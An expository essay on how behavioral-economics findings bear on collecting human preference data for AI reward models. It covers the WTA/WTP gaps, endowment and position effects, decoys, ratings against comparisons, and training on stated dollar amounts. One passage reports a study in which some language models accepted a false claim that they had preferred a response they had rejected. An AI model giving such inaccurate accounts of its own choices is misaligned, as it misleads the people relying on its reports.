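Researchers now use the same method to estimate what AI is worth to its users. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults who use AI chatbots and received 1,491 usable answers in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each respondent saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would accept it to give up access for one month.

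One answer of this kind says little about a person. Someone who refuses $20 might have wanted $21 or $2,000. Across the sample, however, the share who accept rises with the offer, and the researchers fitted a curve to that rise. They used a logit, the same S-shaped formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. For an offer of p dollars:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β ln p)))

Here α sets how willing people are to accept an offer of $1, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises as the offer grows. The logarithm means that raising the offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect in the formula as raising it from $100 to $200.

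The median selling price is the offer that half of users would accept. The formula gives one half when α + β ln p = 0, so:

median WTA = exp(−α/β)

The mean takes another step. A person whose price is $60 keeps access at every offer from $0 to $60, a stretch of 60 dollars. Adding up the share of people who keep access at each possible offer therefore gives the average price. In a graph of that share against the offer, the mean is the area under the curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stop at their highest offer:

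mean WTA = ∫ from 0 to 500 of (1 − P(accept)) dp

In their table of results, the mean rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026, and the median rose from $3.39 to $11.48. (The paper's text gives the 2025 median as $3.40 in one place and $2.27 in others.) Multiplying the 2026 mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus, or benefit beyond what people pay, of $172 billion a year. Using the median instead would give about $16 billion.

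The paper reports the average effects of its variables rather than α and β, but values of about −1.0 and 0.41 reproduce both the median and the mean for 2026. With these values, 27 percent of users would give up chatbots for a month for $1, and about 18 percent would refuse $500. The curve falls so slowly at high prices that the mean of $124.50 depends largely on the cap, which was set at the highest offer, $500. A cap of $200 would give a mean of about $65, and a cap of $1,000 would give about $200. Without a cap, the mean would be infinite because β is below 1. The researchers describe the cap as conservative, which is fair, since 12 percent of respondents refused even $500.

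The wording may explain some of the very low prices. The paper describes the question as asking about "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot", but the printed questionnaire uses "any AI tool". A respondent could take the second version to mean giving up only one tool, which is a small loss for someone who keeps another, and the average respondent used 2.6. The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go through with the deal.

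Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the estimate from any single survey, as long as the question and the cap stay the same. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's update on the project, puts the surplus for July 2026 at $183 billion a year, 58 percent more than in July 2025. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so growth in the number of users accounts for the latest increase.

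### Which price is the right one

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only for selling prices because they considered WTA the appropriate measure for goods people already possess. That rule can be defended in two ways, which sometimes lead to different conclusions.

One defense of a starting point depends on who holds the right. Suppose a bar wants to open on a quiet street. If the residents have a right to quiet, the bar must compensate them, and the least they would accept measures what the noise costs them. If the bar has a right to open, the residents would have to pay it to stay away, and the measure is the most they would pay. By this test, the selling price may be the wrong one for Facebook, because users have no right to free service and the company could start charging. That suggests using the $5.

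The other defense starts from what people regard as normal, whatever their rights. Users have had Facebook for free for years and would experience its removal as a loss. If losses hurt more than missed gains, a buying price leaves out part of the harm, and $99 is the better figure. The same reasoning applies to some improvements. After an oil spill, local people may see a beach cleanup as repairing a loss. The payment they would accept to leave the beach dirty then reflects their view better than the amount they would pay to clean it.

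Both defenses assume that a high selling price reflects a real loss, but it may instead reflect caution, protest or rounding. That is not a reason to trust the buying price more. Protest affects it too, and it was less accurate than the selling price in the lottery experiments that Yechiam and colleagues reviewed.

A more basic objection is that selling prices favor whatever came first. Imagine an app with two layouts that people would like equally if they had used neither. Users of layout A ask for $10 to switch to B. If the company had launched with B, the same users would have asked for $10 to switch to A. Either switch appears to do $10 of harm, so the figure cannot show which layout is better. It measures how much users dislike switching, which matters to a company considering a change but not to one choosing a layout for people who have used neither.

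The choice between the two prices should therefore depend on the decision. When the decision is whether to take something away, the people affected already have what the selling question assumes they have, and their reluctance to give it up is part of the loss the decision would cause. Entitlement still matters for who should bear that loss, but it does not make the loss disappear. When the decision is what to create, nobody has either option yet, and a question that assumes they already have one introduces a loss that no one would suffer. Given the TikTok results, the question must also describe the same alternative as the decision. A regulator considering a ban learns little from how much people would want to be paid to leave the platform while everyone else stays.

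### Questions about a model's behavior

No one appears to have tested these distinctions on judgments of an AI model's behavior. The chatbot surveys were about losing access altogether, a much larger change than a different style of answer. The implications for preference data are therefore inferred from economics.

Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question before it writes anything long, and its developer is considering a version that starts writing at once. The developer could ask current users whether to keep the clarifying questions, or show people both behaviors as new options and ask which they want. Asking whether to keep the questions makes the present behavior the reference point, so it should draw more support for them than presenting both behaviors as new. The answers would then reflect both the quality of the behavior and the inconvenience of change, including the habits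 that people have built around it.

That combination may be what a developer needs when deciding whether to update a product in use, but it usually isn't suitable for training a reward model. The reward model will score answers for future users, many of whom have no experience of the old behavior. Annotators are also poor stand-ins for users who would lose something, because they have no habits to protect. If they favor a response because the form marks it as current, neither defense of the selling price would justify counting that extra support. A comparison that marks neither response as current is better for training.

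Asking only current users creates a separate problem, because people who disliked the clarifying questions may have stopped using the assistant. A developer could mistake the preferences of those who stayed for an effect of the wording. Randomly assigning the two questions among the same users, as Sunstein did with the two prices, would separate these effects, but it would still leave out the people who had stopped using the assistant.

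A distinction like the one between quitting TikTok alone and quitting it together with others also arises in annotation. Suppose a user asks for a job application letter that makes an ordinary career sound exceptional. A job seeker may prefer the most flattering response, since other applicants will use the same tool. The same person might prefer that the assistant write plain letters for everyone, because then no one would need to exaggerate. Both preferences can be sincere, but they imply opposite rewards. If the annotation form includes only the question of which response is better, each annotator must decide whether to judge what the assistant should write for one applicant or for all of them.

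The wording can make both the starting point and the scope explicit:

| | For the person answering | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One behavior already in place | Would you like to keep the way the assistant answers you now? | Should the assistant go on answering everyone this way? |
| Both behaviors new | Which of these two answers would you want to receive? | Which of these two answers should the assistant give to anyone who asks? |

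A developer who needs both the personal and the general view has to ask for them separately, because the two can conflict, as they did for TikTok. They probably agree for most prompts, as they would about a recipe or a corrected line of code. They are more likely to differ when one user's gain depends on what other users receive, as with the application letters.

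## Choosing the response format: what carries over to pairwise comparisons

When a question presents two behaviors as new, people choose between things they do not yet have. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students this kind of question in two of their mug experiments. The students' answers are the closest evidence in economics to a pairwise comparison with no starting point.

### Choosing between a mug and money

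In both experiments, sellers and buyers filled in price lists like those in the Cornell markets. A third group, the choosers, received nothing at first. At each amount on the list, they chose between getting a mug and getting the money.

| Median value of the mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| University of British Columbia, 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

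Sellers and choosers face the same outcomes, since both go home with either a mug or cash and neither spends anything. Differences in wealth therefore cannot explain why sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did. Choosers' valuations were closer to buyers', which suggests that most of the gap between sellers and buyers comes from reluctance to give up the mug rather than reluctance to pay for it.

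Economists call the choosers' figure a choice equivalent, the smallest amount of money that a person would choose over the item. In later experiments, its position relative to the buyers' and sellers' averages varied. Lunn and Lunn (2014), in *What Can I Get For It?*, reanalyzed data from two 2005 papers, one by Ian Bateman and colleagues and one by Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman. In one mug experiment, the choosers' average of $3.31 was near the buyers' $2.82 and far below the sellers' $7.51. In an experiment with chocolate vouchers, the choosers' £2.85 was near the sellers' £3.09 and far above the buyers' £1.52. In one with pens, the choosers' average was slightly below both the buyers' and the sellers'.

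The position of the choice equivalent also depends on how much people like the item. Lunn and Lunn ranked the people in each group by the value they gave, then compared people at the same rank across groups. The choice equivalent was 17 percent of the way up from the buying price to the selling price among the fifth who valued the item least, and 61 percent among the fifth who valued it most. They attribute this to habits from real markets, where a seller who cares little for an item still holds out for what others might pay. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because each person gave only one of the three values.

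A choice equivalent leaves out the loss of the item, but it is not the same as a buying price, and nobody can say it is the true value. An annotator who compares two unmarked responses is in the same position as the choosers. Marking one response could change that, because people are reluctant to give up what they have even when no price is involved.

### Choosing between two goods when one is already yours

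Jack Knetsch showed this in a 1989 experiment with mugs and bars of Swiss chocolate. One class of 76 students received mugs for filling in a short questionnaire and could then swap them for chocolate. Another class of 87 received chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class, of 55 students, chose between the two. In the class that started with mugs, 89 percent ended up with one, compared with 56 percent in the class that chose and 10 percent in the class that started with chocolate.

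The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into score differences between mug and chocolate of 2.09, 0.24 and −2.20. Compared with a free choice, owning the mug first raised the difference by about 1.9, and owning the chocolate first lowered it by about 2.4. Effects of that size would be larger than most real differences between two responses, since a difference of 1 already means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73 times out of 100.

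The effects in the mug and chocolate experiments are probably far larger than anything an annotation form could produce. The students held the mug or the chocolate in their hands and could keep it by doing nothing, whereas an annotator has to click on one response or the other. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler mention an impression from informal pilot experiments that physical possession gave the most consistent effect. Giving students only a chance of receiving a good, or a right to receive it later, seemed to produce weaker effects, and a label on a screen gives an annotator less than either of these.

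### How a marked response could change the scores

To illustrate how loss aversion would work inside a comparison, suppose, with invented numbers, that response A is 3 points better than response B on accuracy and 2 points worse on brevity. The annotator gives losses twice the weight of gains, so λ = 2.

| Starting point | Accuracy | Brevity | Score difference, A minus B | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
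| Below both responses | +3 | −2 | 1 | 73% |
| B marked as the current response | +3 | −4 | −1 | 27% |
| A marked as the current response | +6 | −2 | 4 | 98% |

In the first row, the annotator compares each response with having no answer, so everything good about either response is a gain and λ has no effect. When the form marks B as current, A's extra accuracy is still a gain, but the loss of B's extra brevity counts double, so the annotator prefers B. When the form marks A as current, switching to B would lose 3 points of accuracy, which count as 6, and gain 2 points of brevity, so the same annotator, reading the same two texts, prefers A by a wide margin.

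More generally, let a be the sum of A's advantages over B and d the sum of its disadvantages:

no response marked: a − d

B marked: a − λd

A marked: λa − d

Marking B therefore lowers the difference by (λ − 1)d, and marking A raises it by (λ − 1)a, so the effect of the mark varies from pair to pair. If A is more accurate than B and equally brief, d is 0 and marking B changes nothing. The effect should appear in pairs that trade one quality against another, so a test made up mostly of pairs with an obvious winner could easily miss it. The λ of 2 comes from choices about money, and λ may be quite different for accuracy or brevity.

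The starting point can also lie above both responses, if the annotator has an ideal answer in mind and sees each response as falling short of it. Every difference between the responses then counts as a loss, so the score difference becomes 2 × (3 − 2) = 2, and annotators choose A 88 percent of the time. A also wins in the first row, but a reward model trained on these choices would learn a gap twice as large.

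Some evidence suggests that people do judge against an ideal. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare short stretches of behavior in a simple grid game. A model in which people prefer the stretch that departs less from the best possible decisions fitted their choices better than the usual model, in which people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. In the paper's example, one car is racing toward a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second has lost any points so far, yet most people would say it was driven better. It is a guess that annotators judge text this way, and the experiment did not test whether shortfalls weigh more than gains.

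### Where annotation tasks supply a starting point

Annotation tasks can give one response a head start in at least five ways:

- The form labels one response as the current or default answer.
- The annotator wrote one of the two responses, or the draft behind it.
- One response is an edited version of an earlier answer, which the annotator has already seen.
- The annotator has been talking to one model when an answer from a second model appears beside it.
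- The annotator reads one response first and judges the other as a departure from it.

Some published tasks include such a starting point. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), users asked a language model at least three questions about a topic. In one version, they saw one response at a time and indicated whether they preferred the previous response to the current one. In the other, they saw two responses side by side. The first version resembles a choice between keeping and replacing something, though the study was designed to examine eye and mouse movements, not that kind of choice.

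No known study directly tests how a default or ownership affects annotators. The closest is an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page labeled the rejected response as the one the worker had selected. Workers failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

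Many then defended the text they had rejected. One worker had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Telling people that a response is their choice evidently leads many of them to find reasons for it. This is one part of an ownership effect. The other part would be a change in what they choose later, but Wu did not ask the workers to choose again. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, swapping people's choices did affect their later ones. The workers also saw only one response on the explanation page, so some may have written about the text in front of them without considering whether they had chosen it.

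Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each one that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak.

A starting point would also change human choices most when preferences are weak. Adding 1 to a score difference of 0 raises the share for A from 50 to 73 percent, while adding 1 to a difference of 3 raises it only from 95 to 98 percent. People's weak preferences are already unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their first answers. They chose the same response again in 73.9 percent of the pairs where they had first called one response much better, but in only 58.6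 percent of those where they had called it slightly better.

A developer probably can't fix inconsistent judgments by dismissing a few careless annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which argues that annotators often construct their preferences on the spot, measured how much each person's judgments of harmful content varied within a theme. Most people's judgments varied less than random answers would, but inconsistency increased gradually across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

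### The order of the two responses

Position can influence people's choices without their noticing. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favored the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason.

In two datasets of comparisons between AI responses, annotators slightly favored opposite positions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. They suggest that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' ratings of each response also favored the second, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because they could see both responses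 while rating.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) includes a better check for position bias. Its 33 annotators, all graduate students, preferred the first response in 43 percent of cases and the second in 37 percent. At a different time, the same students rated each response on its own. The responses shown first in the pairs also got the top score more often, in 23 percent of cases against 16 percent for those shown second. Position could not have affected the ratings of single responses, so the first responses were probably somewhat better.

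These averages could hide stronger position biases in individual annotators. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgments from experts, the share of comparisons won by the first option ranged from 52.8 to 70.0 percent across annotators. Some of this variation may reflect differences in taste or in how often people declared a tie. Showing the same pairs in both orders would separate the effect of position from that of quality.

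Language models used as judges have been much more sensitive to order. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 figures of 25 to 75 percent for position bias in GPT-4 and Claude. But *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found almost no lean toward the first option in Jev, a commercial model that picks among listed options.

### Wording and presentation

Wording is the framing effect with the most direct evidence from annotators, because researchers have deliberately changed the instructions and found that choices shift.

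Presentation can matter even when the words are identical. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected human preferences over the same content as text and as audio, and the text and audio preferences agreed at a rate near chance. Listeners were less swayed by length than readers, and their reasons had more to do with the user's needs. A reward model trained on what people prefer to read may therefore predict poorly what they prefer to hear. The result doesn't show which set of preferences is better, and each may be right for its own medium.

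### Adding a third response

Under the Bradley–Terry model and its extensions to larger sets, the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. Marketing researchers have known since the early 1980s that this does not hold for consumers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment, designed by Joel Huber and colleagues. One group chooses between two products that each have some advantage. Another group chooses among those two and a decoy, which is worse in every respect than one of the original products but not than the other. Adding the decoy tends to draw people toward the product that beats it, although it should be irrelevant under the model.

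The effect can be large. *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* (2021) gives the example of a magazine that sold an online subscription and a more expensive one that combined online and print. Of the people offered these two options, 32 percent chose the combined subscription. That share rose to 84 percent when the list also included a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one.

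When an annotator sees only two responses, there is no third response to act as a decoy. But some developers have shown annotators several responses at once and then split the resulting ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and the annotator judged each pair with two other responses in view. If people react to text as they do to magazines, including a response that is similar to A but worse would make annotators prefer A to B more often.

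We found no test of this on human judges of AI text, and results from language models conflict on the direction of the effect. *Instructed to Bias* found decoy effects in models trained to follow instructions, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a bias of this sort when models choose among job candidates. Jev showed the opposite effect when it sorted bank customers' questions into categories, as an extra category similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer. Most extra options changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6 percent of cases, and a near-copy of an existing option did so in 15 percent. Similar options seem to have divided the probability between them. People might show either effect, so a developer who uses rankings of several responses cannot predict which responses would benefit.

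### Rating responses singly or comparing them

Developers most often have to choose between ratings and comparisons, and economics gives a reason to think the choice matters. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payouts. One bet had a high chance of a small prize, such as 9 chances in 10 of winning $10, and the other had a low chance of a large prize, such as 1 in 10 of winning $90. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, which economists call a preference reversal. The size of the prize seems to weigh more when people set a price than when they choose, because a price is also an amount of money.

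Preferences can also reverse when people judge options one at a time instead of side by side. Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that people who saw only one of two dictionaries would pay more for a small one in perfect condition than for one with far more entries but a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. The number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, but a torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect. By analogy, an annotator who sees only one response might penalize an obvious typo and overlook a missing fact that a second response would have revealed.

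Language models also answer differently in the two settings. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models to report how happy or unhappy they would be about gaining or losing sums of money. Their ratings followed a curve when they saw one sum at a time but came close to a straight line when they rated several together. Because the study tested models on money, it is weak evidence about how people rate text.

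For human judges of AI text, the best-known result is a striking one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same responses, and report that the two disagree about 60 percent of the time. Their table of 500 human comparisons gives a milder picture:

| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% |
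| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. Two responses that both score 5 count as equal, even if the annotator would lean toward one when forced to pick. Reversals are less common, but they still occur in about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

It is far from clear that the format causes the disagreements between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority view of three others, and found 62.7 percent agreement when a tie against a winner counted as half. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 percent of the time. Changing the format thus produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The evidence on what each format favors is also inconsistent. According to the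 paper's abstract, people rate dense responses higher but choose the more accurate one in comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, however, a response lost points for density in the ratings but won the comparison because of it.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people both rate and compare responses on 720 pairs, which removed differences between people as a source of noise. The two formats gave opposite winners in 12 percent of cases. Two different people picked opposite winners in 19 percent of cases when both made comparisons, and in 14 percent when both gave ratings. Some of the 12 percent must be ordinary inconsistency, like that found in the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Measuring how much the format adds would also require asking the same people twice in the same format.

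The two formats differed in which pairs people found hard. Of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format, only about a quarter did so in the other. An item that looks ambiguous may therefore only be hard to judge in that format.

Developers usually prefer comparisons because they expect better data from them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did, perhaps because its annotators used the rating scale differently. Their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10 percent of the time, while another did so 81 percent. Comparisons remove differences in leniency because a generous annotator is generous to both responses. They also pick up smaller differences between responses. In the data of Wang and colleagues, annotators as a group still favored one response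 in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

This may matter less for the finished reward model than one would expect. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of data for the same responses and tested them on a standard benchmark. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for plain choices between two responses and 92.7 for choices that also recorded how much better the winner was. Recording the strength of preference thus removed much of the small disadvantage of comparisons.

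The evaluation format may matter more. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared responses, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When human judges rated responses instead, the comparison-trained model raised it by about 4 points and the rating-trained model by about 5. A developer who both collects comparisons and evaluates with them could mistake a match between formats for a better model. A small evaluation in the other format would guard against that.

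For training a reward model, side-by-side comparison with neither response marked is still the sensible default, and a question about the strength of the preference recovers some of what a bare choice leaves out. Ratings are worth adding when it matters whether both responses are bad, which a comparison cannot reveal. The evidence on what can still distort such a comparison is uneven:

| Effect | Route into a comparison | Strength of evidence |
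|---|---|---|
| Response marked as current | Annotators count what a switch would lose | Strong for goods; no test found on annotators |
| Own draft, or a response labeled as one's choice | Annotators look for reasons to favor it | Strong for goods; indirect for annotators, from swapped choices |
| Earlier answer or ongoing conversation | The familiar response becomes the standard for the new one | Inferred from economics; no test found on annotators |
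| Order | The first or last response makes a stronger impression | Human judges: small leans with unclear causes. AI judges: large in some, almost absent in Jev |
| Wording | The question directs attention to certain qualities | Human judges: direct experiments |
| Text or audio | The medium changes what people notice | Human judges: near-chance agreement in one study |
| Third response | Other responses in a ranking change the odds between two | Strong for consumer goods; AI judges: effects in both directions; no test found on human judges of AI text |
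| Judging singly or jointly | Some qualities are hard to judge without a second response | Economics and AI judges; human judges of AI text: only through studies of ratings against comparisons |
| Rating or choosing | Developers convert ratings into comparisons | Human judges: opposite winners in 12 to 14 percent of pairs, partly from ordinary inconsistency |

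## Asking annotators for an amount of money

A comparison shows which response people prefer, and a follow-up question such as "much better or slightly better?" gives a rough idea of how much. Some researchers want a finer measure and ask annotators what they would pay for the better response. The answer is a buying price, so it comes with all the difficulties that economists have found in such prices.

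### What a choice leaves out

The share of annotators who pick a response depends on how easily they notice a flaw as well as on how much it matters. In an invented example, 100 annotators compare two answers that give the dose of a painkiller for a child, one of them dangerously high. They also compare two birthday invitations that are identical except for a spelling mistake in one. Only 70 pick the safe dose, because the dangerous one looks plausible, while 95 pick the clean invitation, because nearly everyone sees the spelling mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in scores is 0.85 for the dose and 2.94 for the spelling mistake, so the reward model's penalty for the spelling mistake is more than three times its penalty for the dangerous dose.

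Votes from real users show a milder version of this. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzes 128,317 comparisons from Arena, a website where people judge anonymous answers from two models. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. All else equal, an answer with a perfect score beats one that scored 7 only 57 percent of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60 percent of the time. In Bradley–Terry scores, the extra length adds 0.41 and the extra accuracy 0.28. Accuracy was still the attribute users valued most overall, and a score of 7 may often reflect a small error. But we can't tell from the votes whether users missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

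### Why comparisons cannot always identify the better model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no method that relies only on which response people prefer for each prompt can always find the model they prefer overall, even if annotators notice everything and never make a mistake.

The proof uses two prompts and two models. Suppose model 1 gives the safe dose but misspells a word in the invitation, while model 2 gives the dangerous dose and a flawless invitation. A parent would rather have model 1. Someone who prints invitations for a living and never asks a chatbot about medicine might rather have model 2. Yet both people prefer the safe dose to the dangerous one and the flawless invitation to the misspelled one, so they give the same answer to every comparison. A training method that receives the same data from both must select the same model for both, which will be the wrong model for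 one of them.

The theorem matters only when a developer has to accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another. If training could produce a model that gives the better answer to both prompts, the comparisons would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum argue that such trade-offs are inevitable in training. The theorem also doesn't rule out asking people which model they prefer as a whole, but Whitfill and Slocum note that a person might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models.

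Annotators disagree in real data, which the theorem leaves out, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from their disagreement. This would solve the problem if annotators were equally error-prone on every prompt, but they were not in the example of the dose and the invitation.

### Training on stated amounts

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask for the strength of each preference in dollars. Their annotators put the better of two responses on top and then typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, y the worse response and y′ the better one, training looks for the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

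Σ (r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

Each term is the squared error between a difference in scores and a stated amount. If annotators would pay $5 for the safe dose and 5 cents for the correct spelling, the score differences settle at 5 and 0.05, regardless of how many people noticed each flaw. Whitfill and Slocum proved that, with enough such answers, this method always finds the model that people prefer. The proof assumes that people's preferences obey the usual axioms of utility theory and that money enters utility linearly, so that every dollar counts the same.

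Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour, made more than 25,000 judgments. Giving an amount with each choice took them 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone. Some of their answers were not in dollars, because the value of one reference improvement was set at 1 and annotators had to state every other improvement as a multiple of it. The annotators also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess a typical amount instead of stating their own.

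The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then checked whether each of two training methods would pick the same model. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without building a separate reward model. The other was Whitfill and Slocum's version of DPO, which replaces the choices with amounts of money. Their version picked the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO.

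The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases. The method based on amounts was right in 44 of these (92 percent) and DPO in 16 (33 percent). The counts overlap because both picks counted as right when the annotator liked the two models equally, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, the method based on amounts picked the preferred model 32 times and DPO 4 times. One would expect DPO to do worse when a model wins on two trivial prompts and loses on an important one, because DPO gives all three the same weight.

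This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about importance, but the test conditions were favorable. The same people gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, and with only three prompts, they can reach a verdict by more or less adding up the amounts they have just typed.

A second experiment replaced the annotators with an existing reward model, whose scores served as the true values. Training on the exact differences between those scores gave an average reward 50 percent higher than training on choices, and it performed better after 2,000 steps of training than DPO did after 14,000. This result shows how useful the strength of a preference would be if developers could measure it perfectly, but the experiment didn't test whether people can state it.

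When Whitfill and Slocum trained a full model on the annotators' real answers, the results were mixed:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the response that annotators preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
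| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The gain of 3 points when another AI model, Claude, judged the importance of each pair is more persuasive, because weighting by stated amount favors the model trained on such amounts. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the loss on style as a sign that training had shifted toward things that matter more. That is plausible, but they give no margins of error for these results, and both models favored the preferred response barely more often than chance. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting version. In the first row, the scores were 50 percent for choices and 65 percent for amounts at a looser setting, and 34 percent for both at a stricter one.

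### One improvement with two prices

The formula treats a stated amount as the difference between two scores, which is the same size in either direction. The most a person would pay to move from y to y′ should therefore equal the least they would accept to move back, but decades of research on the WTA/WTP gap suggest that the two amounts often differ.

Suppose an annotator would pay $1 to replace a clumsy answer with a graceful one, but would want $3.28 in compensation for going from the graceful answer to the clumsy one. The ratio between these amounts matches the average that Tuncel and Hammitt found across all goods. If the data contain both amounts, training finds the difference d that minimizes (d − 1)² + (d − 3.28)². This is the midpoint, $2.14, which the annotator never stated. Both stated amounts are $1.14 away from it, and these gaps are handled as random error in training. If nine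 in ten of the questions had asked about compensation, the result would have been $3.05.

An error that affected every item equally would do little harm, because only the relative sizes of the scores matter when training trades one improvement against another. Wording that differs between topics can distort those relative sizes. A team that works on safety might ask about harm, which is a loss, while a team that works on style might ask about improvements. In the next table, people would pay $2 for a safety improvement and $1 for a style improvement, and every selling price is 3.28 times the buying price.

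| Wording | Safety | Style | Weight of safety relative to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as gains | $2.00 | $1.00 | 2.00 |
| Safety as a loss, style as a gain | $6.56 | $1.00 | 6.56 |
| Safety as a gain, style as a loss | $2.00 | $3.28 | 0.61 |
| Both as losses | $6.56 | $3.28 | 2.00 |

Changing the wording for one topic changes the relative weight by a factor of 3.28, although nobody's preferences have changed. In the third row, it reverses the order of the two improvements, so a developer who had to choose between them would choose style.

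Using the same wording throughout solves this only if the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay is the same for every topic, and it varies among ordinary economic goods. If Tuncel and Hammitt's average ratio of 5.09 for health and safety applied to the safety item and 3.28 applied to the style item, asking about both as losses would give safety a relative weight of 3.10 instead of 2. Whether the higher or lower figure is right depends on the decision, as it did for Facebook.

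Whitfill and Slocum did not test any of this. They asked only about moving from the worse response to the better. This was sensible because it avoids the mixtures in the table, but it means that every amount in their data is a buying price, stated by someone who imagines starting with the worse response. Nobody appears to have asked annotators for both buying and selling prices, so the ratio between them for text could be close to 1. The amounts were also hypothetical, and people tend to state larger sums when they will not have to pay. It is not known whether annotators would state ten times as much to avoid ten times the harm.

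### Prices and ratings as predictors of choice

If a price is a more careful measure of value than a score on an arbitrary scale, it should better predict what people choose. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) tested this in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*. In a laboratory at Ohio State University, about 180 people who had not eaten for three hours valued 144 snack foods on a scale from 0 to 4. One group rated how much they would like to eat each food, with nothing at stake. A second group stated, on the same scale, how many dollars they would pay for it, under rules that made honest answers the best strategy. A third group rated their liking, knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two random foods. Everyone then made 300 choices between pairs of the same foods. An online version with about 200 people used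 80 foods and 200 choices.

The table shows how often people chose the food they had valued more. Guessing would give 50 percent. The lower rows leave out pairs whose values were within 0.5 of each other.

| | Unpaid ratings | Prices | Paid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 78.4% | 71.8% | 76.1% |
| Online | 73.6% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Laboratory, without close pairs | 84.9% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
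| Online, without close pairs | 80.7% | 78.2% | 80.4% |

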